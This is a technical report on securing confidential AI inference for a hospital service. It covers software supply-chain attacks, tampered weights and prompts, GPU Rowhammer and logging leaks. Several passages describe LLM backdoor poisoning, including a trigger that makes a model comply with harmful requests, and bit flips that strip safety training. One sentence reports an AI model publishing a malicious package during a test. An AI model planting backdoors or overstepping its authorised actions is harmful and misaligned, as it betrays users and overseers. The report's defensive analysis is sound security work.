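The last row of the table matters for services that run on Kubernetes. In NVIDIA's design for these services, the VM starts and then fetches a signed container image into its protected memory. The boot measurement covers the code that fetches the image, but may not cover the image itself. If that code accepts any image with a valid signature, anyone who can sign images can change what runs. The software company should have the code check for one exact hash instead.

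### One image the key service refuses and one it accepts

Suppose the company has approved release 14, whose measurement begins with 7c41. An administrator at the cloud provider adds a program to it that copies every prompt to disk, and starts the altered image instead. Its measurement begins with e09b, which is on neither the key service's list nor the hospital's, so the key service withholds K, the key to the weights file, and the hospital's client sends no records. The altered image still runs, but without the weights or any hospital records to copy. To make the report show 7c41, the administrator would have to attack the hardware or its firmware, as Fabricked and DDRop do.

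Now suppose an outsider adds malicious code to a library the company uses. While building release 15, the company's build server downloads the library's newest version, which the attacker uploaded an hour earlier. The library still does its normal job, so the company's tests pass. The company signs the image, measures it as 2d85 and adds that value to the key service's list. The hospital approves 2d85 too.

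When the VM starts, the processor reports 2d85, and the key service finds a match and sends K. The library runs inside the inference program, so it can read K, the weights in main memory and each patient record. The provider's malware scanner can't detect the library there, because isolation also keeps the scanner out of the VM's memory.

### How attackers poisoned LiteLLM twice in 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests to AI models from many suppliers and stores the keys to those suppliers' accounts. It has access to every prompt it forwards. Most users install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site for Python libraries.

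The attack in March began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner. Akamai (2026) describes how a group called TeamPCP stole an access token through a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository and used it three weeks later. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release pipeline and says that all steps in the pipeline shared one environment. The compromised scanner exposed LiteLLM's token for uploading releases to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attacker then bypassed the pipeline and uploaded two malicious versions directly.

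That advisory puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The PyPI figure is probably more reliable because PyPI runs the site and lists the intermediate times. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version.

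According to the official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the malware collected data including SSH keys, database settings, Kubernetes tokens and credentials for code repositories. It also tried to obtain new access tokens from the cloud provider and to read secrets stored with Amazon. In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, as Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports.

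LiteLLM then began signing its container images, releasing from a private repository and allowing only an account tied to one office laptop to publish, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade report. LiteLLM hoped users could be confident that releases were "safe and from us".

In October an attacker compromised LiteLLM. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that someone had committed to a public repository in May, which led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. The team had noticed the exposed key but never revoked it, according to *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA).

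One of the tokens belonged to an owner of the project's GitHub organisation. The attacker used it to switch off the protection on the release code and make the pipeline build from a lookalike repository. A second stolen account approved the release, and a third deleted the pipeline's records. LiteLLM says its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware. IT-Administrator adds that LiteLLM had widened its release permissions that week so that two engineers could ship fixes to customers every day.

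A third attack, in November, hit Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents (Help Net Security, *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*, 2026).

| | LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Microsoft agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 24 March | 21 October | 17 November |
| What the attacker used | A stolen PyPI upload token | Three stolen GitHub tokens | Publishing access to the PyPI project |
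| Time exposed | 2 h 32 min on PyPI | 1 h 44 min on PyPI; 2 h 34 min as container images | PyPI quarantined both versions |
| What the malware sought | Keys, tokens, passwords, cloud secrets | The same, plus browser logins and the gateway's stored AI credentials | Cloud and developer credentials, plus new cloud tokens |
| Where it sent the data | A lookalike of LiteLLM's domain | Another lookalike domain | A public service that collects web requests |

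The three attacks targeted credentials, and the published accounts don't report stolen weights or prompts. But an attacker with stolen administrator credentials can reach the weights through the key service's policy. The October attacker tested stolen Amazon credentials only about four and a half hours after the malware sent them. AI models can also cause such incidents. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its model Mythos 5 had published a malicious PyPI package during a misconfigured security test and that the package ran on 15 systems.

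### Whether isolation or a firewall would have helped

Isolation would not have stopped any of the three packages. Developers' laptops and ordinary build servers have no TEE. In a confidential VM, a package that arrived before approval would have been approved with the rest of the software, like the poisoned library in release 15. The Microsoft package read the settings of up to 300 other running programs, and inside a VM those settings may well include keys.

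The new cloud tokens are also a problem. Eric Paulsen of Coder told Help Net Security that a build system that can request such tokens "is itself a credential". The same is true of a VM whose measurement is on the key service's list. The software company has to remove measurement 2d85 from that list before it re-encrypts the weights under a new key. Otherwise, the malicious library can request the new key.

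A confidential VM built before the malicious release would have been safe if it installed nothing at start-up. Fixing library versions in advance provides this protection. LiteLLM's official container image was not affected by the March attack because its build used a fixed list of versions. PyPI recommends lock files, which also record a hash of each package, so the build server rejects a file that has changed under the same version number. But a lock file protects only until someone updates it, and in October the official image itself was malicious.

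PyPI also suggests a cooldown, a rule that ignores any package version less than about three days old. This would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, since each malicious release stayed on PyPI for less than three hours. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so a company needs a way to let those through. It doesn't protect against malware that stays unnoticed for a week.

Restricting outbound traffic would have helped more than isolation. The hospital's VM has no reason to contact a lookalike domain or a public request collector, so a firewall with a list of permitted destinations would have blocked all three transmissions, though the malware might still have collected the credentials. Build servers are harder to protect this way because many need access to GitHub, and the October malware also checked a file there for the location of further code to run.

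### What signatures, build records and inventories prove

A signature shows that whoever controlled the signing key signed that exact file. The malicious October release had a valid signature. LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days later and switched to keyless signing in November. With keyless signing, the pipeline generally gets a short-lived certificate for each release instead of storing a key, so there is no long-term key to steal. But an attacker who controls the pipeline can still get a certificate.

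Build provenance is a signed record of which source code and build system produced a file. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades how reliable these records are. At its higher levels, a hosted build platform writes the record and keeps the signing key away from the build steps, so a malicious build script can't forge the record.

Provenance checks work well against attackers who bypass the pipeline, because their files lack the usual provenance record. In May, attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, the Python package for Mistral's AI models. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026), the project's repository contained no tag, commit or release run for that version. A build server that required provenance from the project's own workflow would have rejected the malicious version.

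The October attack on LiteLLM was a harder test. The build records for the container image named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", with a hyphen that the real name, "BerriAI/litellm", doesn't have. An automatic check for the exact name would have caught this, but a check that only confirmed the signature would not, and a person could easily have missed the hyphen. If the attacker had put the malware into the real repository, the records would have named the correct source and done little to reveal the attack.

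A software bill of materials (SBOM) is an inventory of the components in an image and their versions. On the morning of the October attack, it would have shown LiteLLM 1.107.0, which looked like an ordinary update. It became useful a few hours later, when companies needed to know which of their images contained that version. An SBOM can also be wrong, because the builder produces it and a tampered compiler can add code that belongs to no listed component.

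Even a complete audit of the official source code of LiteLLM 1.107.0 would have missed the malware, because the attacker had added it only to the published packages.

A reproducible build closes that gap between source and package. If S is the source code, D the dependencies, T the build tools and B the build process, then

M = H(B(S, D, T))

where H is the hash function. Anyone with the same S, D and T should get the same M, so an outsider can rebuild the image and compare the result with the attested measurement. This takes some work, because builds often include timestamps or list files in a varying order. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that all the steps have to be reproducible: compiling the program, building the container image and packaging it for the TEE.

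Rebuilding LiteLLM 1.107.0 from its official source would have exposed the October attack. LiteLLM had made a similar check after the March attack, comparing its earlier releases, back to version 1.78.0, with the matching source code.

But a reproducible build would not expose the poisoned library in release 15. The library is one of the dependencies D, and a lock file makes every builder download the same poisoned copy. The hospital would rebuild the image, get 2d85 and wrongly conclude that the image was safe. To find the malware, it would have to build the library from source as well, or have someone examine the package.

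Shared build tools cause the same difficulty. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a back door to the programs it builds and to new versions of itself, even though the compiler's source code looks clean. Two people who build the same program with such a compiler get the same malicious result.

A transparency log is a public list of releases that allows only additions. It stores the entries' hashes in a tree, so changing or removing an old entry alters the root value, which outsiders can compare over time. Proving that one release is in a log of n entries takes about log₂(n) hashes, which is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, for a million releases.

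If the hospital's client accepts only measurements that appear in such a log, the software company can't secretly run a special image for one customer. Apple uses this approach for Private Cloud Compute, whose client devices send requests only to servers running publicly listed software. A log would also have kept evidence of the October release out of reach of the attacker, who deleted the pipeline's own records. A log entry doesn't show that a release is harmless, so someone has to watch for unexpected entries and inspect them.

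### When the builder is the attacker

These controls are much weaker if the party that builds the image is dishonest. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that leaving the build to one of the parties is enough to break the assurance, even if nobody has compromised the build server. The hospital can't rule out code that reveals its records if the software company builds the image, and the software company can't rule out code that reveals the weights if the cloud provider builds it.

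If the software company wants to read the hospital's records, it can sign a malicious image with its own key and leave the extra component out of the inventory. It can also show auditors clean source code but build the image from a different copy. If it runs the build platform, it can falsify the provenance record too. An independent platform would prevent that forgery, but the accurate record might point to a private repository that the hospital can't read.

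Reproducible builds are the best remedy if the hospital or its auditor has the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that the parties either share ownership of the code or publish it. The software company can do either without revealing its model, because the image only has to load and run weights that are supplied later. A well-designed loader can also run many models and may rarely change, so the hospital wouldn't have to repeat the audit each time the company releases a new model.

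Some components will stay closed-source. For NVIDIA's CUDA library, for example, the hospital can only check that the image contains the file NVIDIA distributes. Where a build isn't reproducible, experts can use tools such as BinDiff to compare the compiled program with its source, though this requires more judgement than comparing two hashes. The parties can also use an image that an outside organisation builds and vouches for, if they can verify its assurances.

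NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is less strict, arguing that the parties don't need unrestricted access to each other's source code and can instead agree on signed files, measured builds, network paths and logging rules. It reserves source review and reproducible-build evidence for high-assurance deployments, especially those where code handles customers' data. The hospital's service is one of these, so the hospital should ask for both.

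Even then, a dishonest company could hide a deliberate flaw in the published source and exploit it later. If an auditor found the flaw, the company could claim it was a mistake.

### Flaws in code that everyone approved

Accidental flaws can give an attacker much the same access, and attestation doesn't reveal them because the flawed code is what the parties approved. LiteLLM's security notices from 2026 include several examples. In versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, the code that checks a user's access key was open to SQL injection, so text from an attacker could run as a database command. Another flaw let an outsider reach management functions without logging in, under certain configurations, by forging part of a web request. A third wrote users' credentials into logs and monitoring data.

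These attackers don't need to control the host, because they can send a request as any customer can. If the service uses end-to-end encryption, the malicious request reaches the VM through the same protected channel as customers' data, so the provider's security systems can't inspect it on the way.

Such flaws are common in parsers because parsers process data from outsiders. If the hospital sends a scanned letter, a parser in the VM has to work out the file's structure. If the file gives a false length for one of its parts, a parser that doesn't check it may overwrite neighbouring memory, which may let the sender run their own code inside the VM. The inference engine is a valuable target because it keeps many customers' prompts in memory at once, so a bug there could send one customer's text to another.

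Programmers traditionally wrote device drivers assuming the hardware was trustworthy, but in a confidential VM the host, which may be hostile, controls many of the devices those drivers use. Reshetova and Bilbao's Linux documentation therefore lists data from emulated devices, shared memory and interrupts among the ways a host could attack the VM's kernel.

The software company has to fix such flaws quickly, and each fix changes M. Fixing them quickly can conflict with transparency. LiteLLM plans to give customers its most severe fixes privately at first, because attackers can use AI agents to turn a published patch into an attack. If the software company did the same, the hospital would have to approve an image without seeing what had changed, or keep using a version with a serious flaw. A reasonable compromise would be to have an auditor read the private fix under a confidentiality agreement.

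### A small image with few network destinations

Each component in the image is another chance for an attacker. If an image has n components and each has an independent probability p of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that each component independently has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year. An image with 300 components would then have a 26% chance of containing at least one compromised component that year, while an image with 30 would have a 3% chance. Real compromises aren't independent, since attackers use credentials stolen through one package to poison the next, but removing components still reduces the risk.

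A malicious package can do harm even if no program uses it. The October and November malware ran whenever Python started. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty container image, adding only the necessary libraries and auditing those. NVIDIA uses a minimal guest system without a full Linux distribution. Such a system might have stopped the March malware from installing itself as a fake "System Telemetry Service" to survive a restart, but not from stealing credentials first.

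Network access can also be restricted. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the TEE has a single predefined tunnel to the host, and programs outside the TEE forward its traffic. The hospital's VM probably needs only four destinations: the storage that holds the encrypted weights, the key service, NVIDIA's attestation service and the hospital's own gateway. The list of permitted destinations has to be precise, because if it includes a cloud provider's whole storage service, an attacker can rent space there and send the data to it.

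The hospital can check that a firewall inside the VM is present, because it is part of the measured image, but malware with full rights in the VM can switch it off. A firewall on the host is harder for malware to reach, so it is the better defence against a poisoned library from an outsider. It is useless if the cloud provider planted the library, because the provider, as the host's operator, can change the firewall and carries all the traffic anyway. If the model runs in the hospital's own server room, the hospital controls the outer firewall, which protects its records but does little for the software company's weights.

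Malicious code could also hide stolen data in the model's answers. If each summary carried 2 kilobytes and the service produced 1,000 summaries a day, copying the 140 GB of weights would take about 190 years, but the key K would fit into a single summary. The software company should therefore keep even the encrypted weights file where outsiders can't download it, so that a leaked key alone is not enough to get the model.

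## Tampered weights, model files and instructions

Even if none of the programs in the hospital's VM is malicious, the summaries can still be wrong, because a language model's behaviour depends mostly on data that those programs load. An attacker can alter the weights, or hide code in the weights file that runs when the VM opens it. They can also rewrite the instructions and settings around the model without changing that file.

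### What the boot measurement covers

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe measurements of the workload's binaries, the operating system and the boot process. The weights are loaded later, as are many smaller items that affect the model's answers.

| Item | Where it usually comes from | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Inference program | The boot image | Anything, but M changes |
| Weights | Encrypted storage | Alter any answer |
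| Adapter (a small set of extra weights that specialises a model) | Storage, sometimes while the service runs | Alter any answer, from a much smaller file |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before each user's text) | A configuration file or database | Tell the model to leave out allergies |
| Chat template (the layout that joins instructions and user text) | The model's folder | Add hidden instructions to every request |
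| Safety filter | Its own weights, plus a threshold in the settings | Let every answer through |
| Routing settings | A configuration service | Send records to a smaller, cheaper model |

The boot measurement M reliably covers only the first row. To cover the rest, the measured code has to hash each item before using it. If W is the weights, A the adapter, P the prompt and template, F the filter and S the other settings, the VM can compute one configuration hash:

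c = H(H(W) ‖ H(A) ‖ H(P) ‖ H(F) ‖ H(S))

If the software company writes the approved c into the image, M covers it, but even correcting a typo in the prompt produces a new M that the hospital must approve. If the image contains only the company's public key and accepts any configuration with a valid signature, M stays the same, but anyone with the signing key can change the prompt without the hospital noticing.

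A better option for the hospital is for the VM to put c in its attestation report. Intel TDX can record c in a run-time measurement register, and on AMD the VM can include c in the data it submits with its report request. The hospital then checks M and c separately. If the VM also sends the five inner hashes, the hospital can see which item changed.

The VM has to hash the copy it will use, after loading it into private memory. If it hashes the file on the host's disk and then reads the file again, the host can swap the file between the two reads. The list of hashes also needs a version number, because encryption with an integrity check keeps out files from anyone who lacks the weights key K but still accepts last year's weights if the company encrypted them with the same key.

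### Code hidden in a model file

Many older model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects, and the instructions can include function calls. The file can therefore run commands while a program loads it, before anyone has sent a prompt. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) names pickle-based loading as one source of run-time vulnerabilities in widely used machine-learning software.

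The hidden commands would run with the loader's permissions in the hospital's VM, which also holds K and the patient records. M would still have its approved value, because the approved loader ran as written.

The safetensors format, which the model repository Hugging Face developed, avoids the problem because its files contain no code to execute. Each file starts with the length of its header. The header gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is raw numbers. A loader only has to copy the numbers to the right places. Its code for reading the header could still have a bug, but that is a much smaller risk than running whatever code a file contains.

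PyTorch, the most common library for training and running models, now refuses most function calls in pickle files by default. An earlier version of this restriction had a flaw that let an attacker's code run, so switching to another file format is safer than relying on it. Some model folders also include Python code for unusual designs, which the loading software runs if the user turns on an option. The software company's loader should accept only safetensors files and ignore any code that comes with them. Since M covers the loader, the hospital's auditor can check that it does both.

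Malicious model files turn up in public repositories. The security company JFrog reported about 100 of them on Hugging Face in early 2024. In February 2025, ReversingLabs described two more with deliberately broken pickle data. The malicious commands came before the broken part, so they ran before the loader reached the error. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either file. Both companies sell security products, and some of the files JFrog found were tests planted by security researchers. The counts are tiny for a repository with over a million models, but they exclude undetected files and are too old to show today's rate.

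### What a signature on a model adds

Model signing applies software signing to a folder of model files. A signing tool hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of such a tool in April 2025.

Checking the signature takes little time compared with the rest of start-up. If one processor core hashes 2 GB a second, it can hash the hospital's 140 GB of weights in 70 seconds. If the company splits the file into 1 GB pieces, many cores can share the work, and the 140 hashes total only about 4.5 KB.

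A signed manifest would stop a cloud administrator from replacing the weights, or a repository from delivering altered ones. Like a signature on software, it doesn't help if someone changes the model before the company signs it.

### Approved weights with a planted behaviour

The company computes the hash of its weights after training. If someone tampered with the training data, the hash is computed from the affected weights and still matches. Such tampering can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

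The best-known experiment on how much data this takes comes from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, with colleagues at Oxford and ETH Zurich. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. They also varied the amount of clean data and used three random seeds for each set-up, for a total of 72 models.

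Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. Then came the trigger, a short fixed string, followed by 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the ones before it. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger counted as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

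For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier studies assumed the attacker controlled a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an unrealistic amount of text for a large model. A person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks, but would still have to get them into the company's training set.

The team also tested other tasks. It continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that the trigger made it switch from English to German. It also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, training the finished model further on a small set of examples, so that the trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface gave similar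 results.

### How far the result reaches

All of these results come from one team, and the pretraining tests stop at 13 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model scaled up in the same proportions would be trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, and 250 documents would make up 0.00003% of them. The tests don't show whether that would still be enough, and checking would be expensive because it would require training a model of that size from scratch.

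Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to plant. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during training. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In the English-to-German test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The experiment therefore suggests that poisoning is easier than people had thought, but it doesn't show that an attacker could make the hospital's finished model omit allergies.

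The fine-tuning results are probably more worrying for the hospital. The software company may well fine-tune its model on example summaries written by contractors. A dishonest contractor would know that their examples go straight into training, and there would be few later training steps that might remove the effect.

Ordinary testing is a weak defence against backdoors. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. The backdoored models also mostly behaved normally when the researchers gave them similar but incorrect triggers, so a near miss is unlikely to help a tester.

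A record of the training can help after a discovery. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe property attestation, in which code inside a TEE hashes the inputs and outputs of an operation and includes the hashes in the attestation evidence. For training, this could tie a data set D and training program T to the resulting weights:

evidence = Sign(AK, [M, H(D), H(T), H(W)])

As before, AK is the processor's attestation key. The evidence doesn't show whether D contains poison. But if someone later finds 250 malicious pages in D, the company can work out which of its models were trained on them, and the hospital can check whether its model is one of those.

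### The Grok prompt change of May 2025

An insider can change a model's behaviour by editing its instructions, without touching the weights. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the person had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, but didn't name them.

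In its own account of this internal failure, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

Hardware isolation alone would have made no difference. M would have been the same even with approved code, weights and hardware.

If xAI had included the prompt in an attested configuration hash, c would have changed at 3:15. That would have helped only if someone had been checking c and could act on a mismatch. The hospital's client can check c and refuse to send records if it doesn't match. People reading posts on X have no such client, so X's own servers would have had to do the checking. The person who got around the review might also have been able to add the new hash to the approved list, so approval would need a second person whom the first can't bypass.

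A public record can help outsiders learn of a change sooner. A prompt on GitHub is only a copy, and the company can run a different one. If the VM refuses to start with any prompt whose hash isn't in a transparency log, every change has to appear in the log before it takes effect. Journalists could then have read the new instruction on the morning of 14 May instead of inferring it from strange replies. This wouldn't have prevented the change, but an employee may hesitate if they know the text will be public and timestamped.

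A company that wants to keep its prompt secret can log only its hash and show the text to an auditor. The hospital would see that the prompt had changed and could ask the auditor about it.

The record also has to cover everything that feeds text to the model. In July 2025, after xAI had started publishing its prompts, Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, a change that hashing only the main prompt would not have detected.

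### Flipping a bit while the model runs

Every check so far happens when the VM loads something, but a Rowhammer attack changes data afterwards. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in tightly packed rows. When a program reads one row many times in quick succession, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. The attacker reads only their own memory, but the flipped bits may belong to someone else.

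Researchers had known this about main memory for a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed it on a separate graphics card. The attack produced eight bit flips on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory. The attacker and victim took short turns on the same card, and the attacker arranged for the victim's weights to land on a bit that was known to flip.

The damage depends on which bit it is. A 16-bit weight has this value:

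w = (−1)^s × 2^(E−15) × (1 + m/1024)

Here s is the sign bit, E is a five-bit exponent and m is a ten-bit fraction. Flipping the highest bit of E from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates everything the model computes from it. Flipping a bit of m changes the weight by at most half its value.

Flipping one bit in a weight's exponent cut the average accuracy of five image-recognition models from about 71% to less than 0.1%. Flips in the fraction had almost no effect. The study didn't test language models. A service that suddenly answers nonsense is easy to notice, but subtler damage would need several flips in chosen places. *PrisonBreak*, a paper by an overlapping group, reports in its title that 25 or fewer flips can make a language model ignore its safety training.

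### Error correction and the attacks of 2026

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised switching on error correction (ECC). On these cards, ECC probably stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one flipped bit in each group and detect two. If three bits flip, it may change the data to a wrong value without reporting an error. ECC slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3 to 10%.

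Four more attacks followed in 2026. They shifted the main target from the weights to the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory a program can reach. The flip counts in the table are for the A6000 with ECC off and come from a comparison in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which also presents its own attack.

| Attack | Flips per GB | What the attacker achieved | With ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
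| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined the accuracy of image models | Blocked |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host computer | Blocked |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host computer | Blocked |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host computer | Blocked |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Crashes and control of the host computer | Still worked |

GeForge and GDDRHammer worked only if the host's IOMMU, which restricts the parts of main memory a device can reach, was switched off. *GPUBreach* (2026) gained control even with the IOMMU on. The French trade report *GDDRHammer et GeForge* (2026) adds that GDDRHammer examined 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory and that GeForge also produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card.

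Press accounts of error correction (ECC) are less reliable than the papers. Sims wrote in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that ECC could only slow the April attacks, whereas the GPUThor paper states that ECC stopped all of them. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported that GPUThor gives full control of the host with ECC on for all four cards tested. The GPUThor paper shows this only for the A6000. The researchers rented the other three cards (the A4000, A4500 and A5000) from a cloud provider that offers no way to switch ECC on.

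GPUThor gets more bit flips because it reads the rows next to its target much more often than the decoy rows that divert the memory's built-in defence. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped every program on the card until a reset. Lin and colleagues also found one triple flip that ECC repaired wrongly. After four days of preparation, they used it to take over the host in less than two minutes, with the IOMMU on.

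### Whether this reaches a data-centre GPU in confidential mode

NVIDIA's isolated data-centre GPUs mostly use HBM inside the GPU package instead of GDDR6. The 2025 study got no bit flips on an A100, and the 2026 study got none on an A30, which both use HBM. Neither study lists a test on an H100 or B200. The H100's memory corrects some errors inside the chip, which can hide single flips, but both teams warn that this makes an attack harder, not impossible.

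The Next Web calls the A100's vulnerability an open question, because its error correction belongs to the same class as the A6000's. A triple bit flip could defeat it in the same way, but someone would first have to produce bit flips on that card.

NVIDIA's confidential mode also prevents customers from sharing a GPU, because it assigns whole GPUs to a single VM. GPUHammer needed two customers' data in the same part of one card's memory, so Lin, Qu and Saileshwar argue that confidential mode blocks their attack, though they didn't test it. The argument seems sound for the hospital's service, because its users send prompts, not GPU programs, and the cloud provider can't run its own programs on a GPU that belongs to the confidential VM.

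A poisoned library inside the VM could run the attack, but the attacker would usually gain little, since the library can already read the weights and prompts. The risk is more realistic where a company runs customers' own GPU code under a restricted account in the same VM. Even then, the step from the GPU to the host's memory might fail, because the H100 stops a compute engine that has used protected memory from reaching anything outside that memory. None of the published Rowhammer studies has tested that combination.

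NVIDIA's August 2026 guidance, relayed by OSG (2026), a computing network for researchers, also recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU. NVIDIA says that ECC alone isn't a complete mitigation and suggests data-centre products where more assurance is needed. A driver update alone doesn't fix the problem.

Attestation won't reveal a bit flipped after loading, because M and c describe what the VM loaded. The software company can add a low-overhead check by having the VM hash the weights in GPU memory again every hour and compare them with the signed manifest. The VM can also watch the GPU's count of corrected errors, because a sudden rise may indicate hammering. Lin and colleagues caution that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

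### Checking where an answer came from

Re-hashing the weights shows that the right model is in memory but not that it produced a particular answer. Suppose the software company runs a 70-billion-parameter model and a cheaper 7-billion-parameter one in the same VM, and someone changes the routing so that the hospital's records go to the smaller one. The hospital would still get a valid report and plausible summaries.

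Chantasantitam and colleagues built a system called EVOLVE for this case. It adapts proof of execution, a technique from small embedded devices, to confidential VMs.

1. Before deployment, a modified compiler rewrites the service's code so that most writes to memory, and calls whose destination the program chooses while running, go through a monitor.
2. The monitor is part of the VM's firmware, so the boot measurement covers it.
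3. The client names the model it wants and sends its input.
4. The monitor sets a flag to 1 and notes which code belongs to that model. If any other code tries to write the answer, or a call goes somewhere it shouldn't, the flag drops to 0.
5. The processor signs a report that covers the input, the output and the flag. The client accepts the answer only if the hashes match and the flag is 1.

On Intel TDX, a request took 1.07 times as long on average with decision trees and 2.13 times as long with simple neural networks, both of which are tiny compared with a language model. EVOLVE's monitor covers only writes by code that the modified compiler has processed. The hospital's model does nearly all its work on a GPU, using NVIDIA's closed-source libraries, so the design would need equivalent monitoring there before it could verify the computation behind a summary.

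The monitor also wouldn't detect a Rowhammer bit flip, because no instruction writes the changed bit. It would miss a backdoor too, because the approved model itself produces the bad answer.

Until something like EVOLVE works on GPUs, the hospital can use a cruder test. It can send a few invented patient records every day, with random sampling switched off, and compare the summaries with earlier ones. Small differences are normal, because batching slightly changes the arithmetic. A corrupted exponent or a switch to a smaller model would probably stand out. So would a new instruction to leave out allergies, if it applied to every record. The invented records have to look like real ones, or a dishonest operator could recognise them and send only those to the approved model.

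## Leaks through permitted access: staff, logs, spare copies and the public interface

Hardware isolation keeps people from reaching into a confidential VM, but it doesn't restrict what the approved software sends out. The processor handles a summary sent to a doctor and a log entry sent to a disk the same way, as ordinary writes to shared memory. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that code that sends its data to another server, deliberately or by mistake, destroys confidentiality without breaking the hardware's encryption.

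Hardware can stop outsiders from copying data off the machine, but it can't stop the approved software from doing so. Descriptions of the technology can obscure this difference. The ACLU of Oregon, a civil-liberties group, lists data confidentiality among the promises behind Meta's AI service for WhatsApp, and explains it as meaning that nobody can copy data off the machine.

### Where a patient record goes after the summary

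If the hospital sends 1,000 records a day, each 16 KB, and the inference program logs every request for 30 days, the log will hold 30,000 records in about 480 MB. Anyone with permission to search the log can read them without needing access to the hypervisor or the key service.

Logs can also capture text by accident. A program that can't process a record might log "unexpected input near: no penicillin allerg" to help its developers find the fault. A safer program logs only fixed codes and rounded numbers, such as "error 14, about 4,000 tokens". Rounding avoids the length leak described earlier.

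Crash reports pose the same problem on a larger scale, because a busy server has many patients' prompts in memory when it fails. The software company can limit each report to an error code and where in the program the failure happened, but its engineers will then take longer to find some bugs.

If an AI provider keeps chat logs, a court can demand them. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT users' logs, including deleted chats and chats from its business interface, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews. The article also describes Confer, an AI assistant by Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the Signal messenger. Confer stores past conversations only in encrypted form, with a key that stays on the user's devices, so its operator has no readable history to hand over.

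Many services also keep a retrieval store, a database of documents that the program searches for material to add to a prompt. The store usually represents each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to turn embeddings back into text. The model recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly and could recover patients' full names from clinical notes. If the hospital's retrieval store runs outside the VM, its embeddings therefore need the same protection as the records.

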